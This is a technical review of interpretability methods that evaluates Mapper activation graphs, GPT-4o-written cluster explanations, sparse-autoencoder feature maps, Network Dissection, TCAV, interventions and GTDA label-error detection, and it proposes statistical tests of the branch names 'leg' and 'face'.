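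Vague explanations can also score well. "Words used in an economic context" would describe many clusters from a text about national economies, before and after rewording. Such explanations are more likely because GPT-4o is prompted for common usage and isn't given the option of answering that the members have nothing in common. A score of 0.8 would be weak evidence if explanations of unrelated nodes typically scored 0.7, so interpreting it requires knowing that baseline.

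### Six experts and 26 cases

Yan and colleagues tested the tool with one master's student, three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. Their fields were computational linguistics, explainable AI, natural language processing and machine learning. All knew language-model vectors well, but none had used Mapper.

The data were 27,504 words from the CIA World Factbook, and the vectors came from the version of BERT without the extra training on prepositions. Each session lasted 90 minutes and included a short tutorial, 10 minutes of free exploration and 20 minutes in which the expert interpreted parts of the graph while thinking aloud. The experts saw an example trajectory but did not have to work with one, because people in a pilot study had found trajectories hard to use under time pressure.

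The researchers identified 26 cases in which an expert used GPT-4o's explanations to interpret part of the graph. The experts confirmed the explanation in 19 cases, rejected it in 3, were undecided in 2 and gave no clear judgement in 2. The supplement lists the cases and whether each expert had an interpretation before reading GPT-4o's.

| Expert's view beforehand | Cases | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided or not reported |
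|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete hypothesis | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| General expectation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear hypothesis | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Experts with a concrete hypothesis rejected two of seven explanations, while the others rejected one of nineteen. Perhaps people accept an explanation more easily when they have none of their own. But the difference could easily be due to chance. If the three rejections were spread at random over the 26 cases, at least two would fall among the seven with a concrete hypothesis about one time in six.

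One expert could not interpret a node that contained words such as "continue", "remain" and "account". GPT-4o suggested that the node was about verbs in an economic context and ongoing states. The expert checked the sentences, found the suggestion plausible and concluded that the node represented continuity. "Account" does not obviously fit continuity, and the expert might have accepted a different explanation just as readily.

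In another case, the same expert compared two components with the word "resource" and thought that one was about island countries and the other about mainland countries. GPT-4o's explanation was that one was about "abundance or lack" and the other about "scarcity". The expert rejected this because lack and scarcity mean nearly the same thing, and remarked that the consistency score of 0.92 could be misleading. The explanation was still useful because the disagreement led the expert to reread the sentences, find island countries in both components, and begin to doubt the original hypothesis too.

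The experts liked the speed of the explanations, but one called them "mostly accurate but a bit generic". Another said they would not read an explanation with a very low score. A third could not decide whether the explanation of a long path was right, because checking it meant reading the sentences in every node.

In the study, experts often found the explanations plausible after looking at the data. The study did not measure how often the explanations were right, because it had no independent answers to check them against. A future study could secretly replace some explanations with ones written for other nodes. If experts confirmed many of the replacements, their confirmations of the real explanations would be weak evidence that those explanations are right.

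### Other settings and ball mapper

The consistency score also does not test the existence claim, because the graph stays fixed. Yan and colleagues built graphs of the last layer of the BERT model trained on prepositions with 20, 50 and 80 intervals, and followed the labels "SocialRel" (social relations), "Originator" and "Agent". At 20 intervals, all three were in one component. At 50, "Originator" had separated from the other two, and at 80 all three were almost completely separate.

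GPT-4o wrote a plausible explanation for a component at each setting, emphasizing origin at 20 intervals, social relations at 50 and ownership at 80. Each explanation may be correct for its component, but the explanations do not show which division best represents the vectors.

Yan and colleagues also applied ball mapper, which uses no lens, to the same layer with the same ε. Most components again followed the labels, as in the ordinary graph, but the connections inside them were more complex. One component mixed the three labels above, which they took as a sign that the model had difficulty telling them apart. This is doubtful, because the labels separated almost completely at 80 intervals. The model's errors would be better evidence, especially since Rair and colleagues found components with mixed true labels but nearly uniform predictions.

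The "EndTime" tokens formed two components in the ordinary graph but only one in the ball mapper graph, which also casts doubt on the division that the "until" trajectories were meant to explain. Every member of a ball is within ε of its centre, so ball mapper can connect vectors only through steps of at most ε. If both graphs used the same vectors, the two groups must have been connected in the full data, and the ordinary graph separated them because of its slices or its minPts setting. The position of "until" might then affect the length of its vector, which determines the slice, without creating a gap between two groups.

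### Graphs of sparse-autoencoder features

Mapper-type graphs can also show the features of a sparse autoencoder, the learned directions that combine to form each activation vector. Each point is then a feature, so a node groups similar features rather than similar words. To name the features, researchers usually have a language model summarize the text that activates each one most strongly.

These summaries can miss what a feature responds to. If a feature is active on whatever word follows "prime", its strongest examples might be "minister", "number" and "time", and a summary of these words would not mention "prime". A graph of features from GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, correctly grouped together a large set of such "previous token" features, but the machine-written explanations misdescribed most of them. A reader who relied on the explanations would have missed what the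 features had in common.

The GPT-2 Small graphs also show how easily a reader can select evidence for a trend. Along one long branch, only some of the features in each node fit an apparent progression from general ideas, through more active terms, to particular people and organizations. The middle node also had features for sports and video games, and the node at the specific end had many for mathematics and programming.

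Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, narrowed the search by starting from lists of concepts. They studied about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. One list has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. For each concept, their tool retrieves the features whose machine-written explanations score above 0.5 in similarity to the concept's name. It then arranges these features with ball mapper, according to the angles between their directions. By default, it shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features.

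Yan and colleagues describe one node, which contained features for sugar, honey and bees, as a boundary between food and animals. The tool grouped the features by their directions, not their explanations, so this is some evidence of a real connection in the model. But the explanations still determine the features' names and which features are chosen. If a feature for pollen had a poor explanation, the tool would not retrieve it, and the graph could show a gap where the full set of features has none. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of the features they find depends heavily on the quality of the explanations.

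Another difficulty is that an explanation may leave out some of what a feature responds to. In several layers, a search for "fox" returned features related to Fox News, with a feature for "wolf" as the nearest neighbour in the same node. Perhaps the Fox News features also respond to the animal. Testing them on sentences about foxes in a forest would help to find out.

### Applying the methods to images

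For image classifiers, the greatest benefit of automated explanations may be that researchers no longer have to choose which nodes to name. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-4o took about 3 to 3.5 seconds to explain and check a node. The World Factbook graphs had about 823 nodes per layer on average, so a complete layer would take roughly 45 minutes. A model that accepts images could try to name every node in TopoAct's graph of layer 4c, including those that Rathore and colleagues did not describe. Researchers should show it only the part of each photograph in the vector's receptive field, and let it answer that the parts have nothing in common.

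The idea behind trajectories also applies to images. For the leg and face branches, a researcher could start with a photograph of a horse's leg and change the fur, the background and the shape one at a time. After each edit, the researcher could check whether the network's activation vector at the same position still belonged to the leg branch. If changing the shape moved the vector out of the branch but changing the fur or the background did not, "leg" would be a better name than "fur". The researcher should repeat the edits on several photographs and report all the results, including any unexpected movements of the vector.

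## Tests by concept labels, intervention and outside records

Human readers and language models can make the same mistake about a cluster, so photographs on which people have already outlined the legs, wheels and grass provide a more independent check of what the cluster means. Interventions on the activations can test whether the network uses that information.

### Photographs labelled for parts and textures

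Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several labelled image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden can therefore help decide between names such as "leg" and "animal". It is less useful for "tread", because its texture labels apply to whole images.

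Bau and colleagues used Broden to name single channels. For each channel, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They then enlarged its grid to the size of the image, marked the area above that value and compared this area with every labelled concept. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = (area both marked and in the concept) / (area marked, in the concept, or both),

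with both areas added up over all relevant images. A channel counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with that score.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low. The share of a channel's marked area that must lie in the concept to reach it depends on the concept's size. If the marked area and the concept each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels, the required share is 7.7 per cent. If the concept covers 5 per cent and the marked area stays the same, the share rises to about 42 per cent. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged, which supports comparisons between networks but not the concept name given to any one channel.

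Raters also judged whether each name described most of 15 highlighted image patches. Among channels that people could interpret, they accepted 71 per cent of the names in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 91 per cent in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first.

Part of the gap comes from Broden's vocabulary. As *CoSy* (2024) also notes, the method can only give names that are in the labelled dataset. For example, it gave the name "crosswalk" to a channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines". Similarly, "leg" could be the best available name for a branch but still be inaccurate.

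### Applying the labels to a branch

Using Broden to check a Mapper branch would extend the method of Bau and colleagues, who did not score groups of activation vectors. A researcher could run InceptionV1 on Broden's photographs and assign each new vector to a node if it lies within ε of one of the node's core points in the same slice, then look up the labels at the centre of the vector's receptive field.

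IoU would be a poor score for such a small group because it penalises a branch for leaving out some legs, and the reading "leg" does not imply that the branch contains them all. The branching node of the leg and face fork holds about 0.13 per cent of the vectors. If legs cover 2 per cent of all positions, a branch of that size cannot score much above 0.06, even if every member lies on a leg. It would be better to compare the share of the branch's members that lie on legs with the share among vectors of similar length outside the branch. Shares of 70 and 10 per cent, for example, would support "leg". The same comparison for "horse", "grass" and "brown" would show whether another name fits better.

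Even then, a vector centred on a leg may owe its values to grass elsewhere in its receptive field.

The branches could not have been checked by naming channels, because a branch can match a concept that no single channel detects. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of one layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer separated the classes exactly as well as the original but had 80 per cent fewer distinct concept detectors. A rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them, so a Mapper graph with the L2 norm as the lens and DBSCAN on ordinary distances would be identical before and after.

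### Concept activation vectors

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also objects that Network Dissection does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. Suppose a layer has two channels, the first responding to brown fur and the second to legs, and the score for "horse" is twice the value of the first channel. The second channel could match the "leg" labels perfectly, and so could a cluster of vectors with high values in that channel, but the network would not use either to recognize horses.

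*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a test of whether a class score responds to a concept, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It has three steps:

1. A researcher collects photographs that show the concept and random photographs for comparison, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction v that points from the random side to the concept side is the concept activation vector.
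2. For each photograph x of a class, the researcher calculates how fast the class score changes when the activations move a very small distance along v. This is the dot product of v with the gradient of the class score.
3. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this value is positive.

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score in most photographs, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the class score in most of them. This measure counts only whether each effect is positive or negative, so a tiny effect in every photograph gives the same result as a large one.

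A classifier trained on random photographs still produces a direction, so *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* proposes training the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with scores from classifiers trained on two random sets, and requires a p value below 0.01.

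Recent work on TCAV deals largely with this variation. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the network as fixed and identifies two sources of randomness, the sampling of the input photographs and the sampling of the concept and comparison photographs that determine v. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual remedy of averaging the scores over several random sets and then applying the t-test.

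Averaging makes the score more stable, but a statistically significant result can still be unimportant. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.51 over 500 runs, tested against 0.5, gives a t value of about 2.2, which most researchers would call significant. The average should therefore appear next to the p value.

The repeated runs also use the same concept photographs, so they cannot reveal a fault in those photographs. In the two-channel example, suppose every leg in the concept set belongs to a brown horse and the comparison photographs show neither legs nor brown fur. The classifier may then find the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two channels. Moving along v raises the "horse" score in every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 in every run, even though the network ignores legs. If the concept set instead showed legs of all colours, and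 the comparison set contained as many brown animals, v would be close to (0, 1) and the effect on the "horse" score would be close to zero.

Rathore and colleagues cite TCAV in their review of earlier work but do not report applying it to their branches. To do so, a researcher could train the classifier to separate a branch's vectors from vectors of similar length outside it. This would require no concept photographs, which removes the risk of choosing them badly. The resulting direction would have no concept label, so TCAV would test whether the network uses what the branch's members share without identifying what that is.

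### Removing and adding a direction

TCAV measures the effect of a very small step. A larger intervention changes the activation vector h itself and runs the rest of the network on the result. If v has length 1, removing the direction gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

and adding a chosen amount a gives

h′ = h + av.

In the two-channel example, a vector with the values (3, 4) gives a "horse" score of 6. Removing the leg direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), and the score is still 6. Removing the mixed direction leaves (−0.5, 0.5), and the score falls to −1. The fall is evidence that the network uses the mixed direction, but a researcher who had called that direction "leg" would wrongly conclude that the score depends on the leg direction.

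The negative value is also a problem because many convolutional layers set negative sums to zero, so later layers may never have received a vector like (−0.5, 0.5) in training. The output could change because the vector is unusual rather than because it has lost something the network needs. A milder intervention sets the component along v to its average among comparison vectors instead of to zero. The researcher should also make changes of the same size in other directions, preferably ones that lead to other real vectors, to see how much they change the output.

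If changing a vector does not change the output, the network may still use the property, because the same information may remain elsewhere. A horse has several legs, for example, so changing the vector at one position would leave information about legs at other positions. The researcher would have to change every position that belongs to the branch. Other directions in the layer could also carry a copy of the information.

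TopoAct's published cases do not include an intervention of this kind. Rathore and colleagues proposed the fork between legs and faces after inspecting the images in its nodes, but they have not shown what InceptionV1 would do without it.

### Graphs of predictions

Stronger outside checks exist for a related kind of graph. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) presents GTDA, a method that starts with a graph linking each data point to similar ones and uses a classifier's predictions to slice the data. For photographs, the starting graph links each image to its five nearest neighbours, using one vector per image from the last convolutional layer. Each class's predicted probability serves as one lens.

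GTDA cuts one lens at a time. It finds the class whose probability varies most within a group, divides the range of that probability into two slightly overlapping halves and splits each half into connected pieces. It repeats this until the pieces are small enough, then merges the smallest ones and draws an edge wherever two pieces share a point. It also adds weaker edges to join isolated parts.

Liu and colleagues developed this procedure because ordinary Mapper produced too many tiny pieces. Using ten intervals for each of ten lenses gives 10 billion possible combinations, far more than the roughly 13,000 photographs in one of their datasets. In the ordinary Mapper graph they show of these photographs, about 28 per cent of the images were in very small pieces or counted as noise.

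TopoAct and GTDA take different inputs, so their graphs can support different conclusions. A point in TopoAct is one position in an image at a hidden layer, and TopoAct builds its graph without using predictions. GTDA represents a whole image, X-ray or gene variant as one point and deliberately groups points with similar predictions. Nodes with uniform predictions are therefore expected in GTDA, and its results are not evidence for names such as "leg". GTDA is more useful for finding places where the predictions and the known labels disagree.

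To find wrong labels in a dataset, Liu and colleagues spread the training labels through the graph, step by step, so that each point receives a mixture of the labels around it. The estimated error of a prediction is 1 minus the share of the mixture that agrees with the prediction. Suppose a network predicts that a chest X-ray is abnormal, and 90 per cent of the mixture agrees. The estimated error is 0.1. If the dataset labels the X-ray as normal, the apparent error is 1, and the large difference suggests that the label is wrong.

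### Expert labels, gene records and mislabelled cars

A text-mining program labeled the dataset's 112,120 chest X-rays from radiologists' reports. Experienced radiologists had labeled 810 of the test images in an earlier study, and their labels showed that 222 of the original normal or abnormal labels were wrong. GTDA flagged 265 of the 810 original labels, and 138 of those were wrong. A random choice of 265 would have found about 73 wrong labels.

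GTDA therefore nearly doubled the number of errors found for the same amount of checking. It missed 84 wrong labels and flagged 127 correct ones. In the component with the most wrong labels, 14 of the 17 labels it flagged were wrong, but in two components with three wrong labels each, it found none.

A second test used 23,376 variants of the gene BRCA1 from ClinVar, a public database that records whether variants are likely to cause disease. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the variants and used GTDA to estimate its errors. They evaluated the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction receives a higher error estimate than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5.

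| Data | Outside check | Result with GTDA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Expert labels | 138 wrong labels among 265 flagged | About 73 at random |
| Chest X-rays | Expert labels | AUC of 0.75 for finding wrong labels | 0.60 with the model's own confidence |
| BRCA1 variants | ClinVar labels | AUC of 0.90 for finding wrong predictions | 0.66 with the model's own uncertainty |
| BRCA1 variants | ClinVar labels | Test accuracy of 86% after changing suspect predictions | 78% before |

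The rise in test accuracy is useful, but it does not show that the shape of the graph caused it. GTDA had access to the labels of nearby training variants, while the classifier's uncertainty does not use them directly. Spreading the same labels through the original neighbour graph would be a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can estimate errors about as well, and see GTDA's advantage in the map that a user can inspect.

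Liu and colleagues also studied 2,031 variants for which GTDA's own error estimate was badly wrong. These lay in 771 nodes, and 662 of the nodes (86 per cent, although they print 81) contained at least one variant with insignificant or conflicting records. They conclude that unreliable labels often explain the bad estimates. However, the percentage needs a baseline, because a node with many variants is likely to contain one with such a record by chance. If one variant in ten had such a record, 88 per cent of nodes with 20 variants would contain at least one.

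In another BRCA1 check, which had a better baseline, variants from the same protein-coding stretch of the gene tended to lie in the same component. Liu and colleagues shuffled the variants' vectors 10,000 times, rebuilding the graph each time, and none of the shuffled graphs met their criterion for such grouping. The leg and face branches lack a null model of this kind.

The image test is the closest to a reading of a Mapper graph. While browsing a group of photographs that a ResNet-50 had mostly classified as gas pumps, Liu and colleagues found seven labeled "cassette player" that showed cars. They suggest that the photographs came from sales listings that mentioned a cassette player. Anyone can confirm the labeling errors by looking at the photographs.

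They then trained 100 models and found the group again in every graph, with all seven images meeting the criteria in 74 of them. On average, a model misclassified only 1.3 of the seven, so a list of its errors would have left out most of the group. None of 10,000 random groups of seven met the same criteria. But the stability test was easier to pass than it sounds, because they retrained only the network's last layer. The vectors that determine each image's neighbours come from an earlier layer, so the neighbour graph should have been the same in all 100 runs.

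### Correcting training where classes separate late

Rathore and colleagues proposed using either more training images or more channels in later layers when the network still confuses classes that fork at some layer. The retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues does not test this proposal, because it selected examples by the accuracy of their nodes rather than selecting pairs of classes by the layer at which they fork.

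A good test would separate the value of the graph from the value of extra data. More images of horses and deer will probably help a network that confuses them, whatever its Mapper graph looks like. A researcher could select pairs of classes that the network confuses equally often, half of which fork at an early layer and half at a late one, and add the same number of images for each pair. If the late pairs improved no more than the early ones, the layer of the fork would not help predict where extra images are most useful.

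### A test of the leg and face names

A small experiment could test whether the names "leg" and "face" fit the two branches. Its design and arithmetic do not come from any published study.

The researcher first fixes the graph of layer 4c, with the settings Rathore and colleagues used for this fork, and writes down which nodes belong to each branch. The branching node belongs to neither, so its vectors do not count. The researcher then runs InceptionV1 on photographs not used to build the graph, assigns the new vectors to nodes by the rule given above, and draws ten of these vectors at random from each branch, with no more than one from any photograph.

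A judge who has never seen the graph receives the 20 image patches in random order. Each patch shows only the vector's receptive field. The judge sorts each one as "leg" or "face" without knowing how many come from each branch. If the judge is guessing, the probability of 15 or more correct answers is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021.

The numbers in the first bracket are the numbers of ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 answers right. A judge who knew there were ten of each could use the last few patches to balance the piles, so the answers would not be independent and this calculation would not apply.

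The branch must be fixed beforehand because, if a researcher ran one such test on each of TopoAct's 54 graphs, about 1.1 would pass by chance (54 × 0.021). Keeping the overall risk of a false pass below 5 per cent would require at least 18 correct answers out of 20 in each test. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time would reach 18 only about one time in five, compared with about four times in five for 15. A survey of all the graphs would therefore need more patches per branch.

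A pass would not rule out the rival names "animal" and "human". A second judge could sort the same patches by those names, but only patches where the two pairs of names give different answers can help distinguish between them. If there were four such patches and all of them supported "leg" and "face", there would still be a 1 in 16 probability of that result by chance, so the researcher may have to search for more.

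Testing the claim that the network uses the leg direction to recognize horses requires a separate experiment. For the leg branch and the face branch, the researcher subtracts the average of comparison vectors of similar length from the average of the branch's vectors, then scales the result to length 1 to get the branch's direction. The researcher then takes 20 new photographs of horses with visible legs and finds the positions assigned to the leg branch. At these positions, the researcher moves the vectors a fixed distance against the leg direction and, in a separate run, the same distance against the face direction. If the network uses the leg direction to recognize horses, moving against it should lower the "horse" score more than moving against the face direction.

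If neither direction had a systematic advantage, the first change would have the larger effect in 15 or more of the 20 photographs with the same probability of 0.021. In a matching test with photographs of people wearing wigs, the face direction should affect the "wig" score more than the leg direction does. That result would rule out the leg direction simply having a larger effect on every class.

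Even with both results, the name "leg" could be wrong, because the direction might represent brown fur. Repeating the horse test with white and grey horses would help rule this out. The researcher could also add the leg direction at a few positions in photographs of empty fields. If this raised the "horse" score more than adding the face direction at the same positions did, the network would be responding to the leg direction without any horse in the picture.
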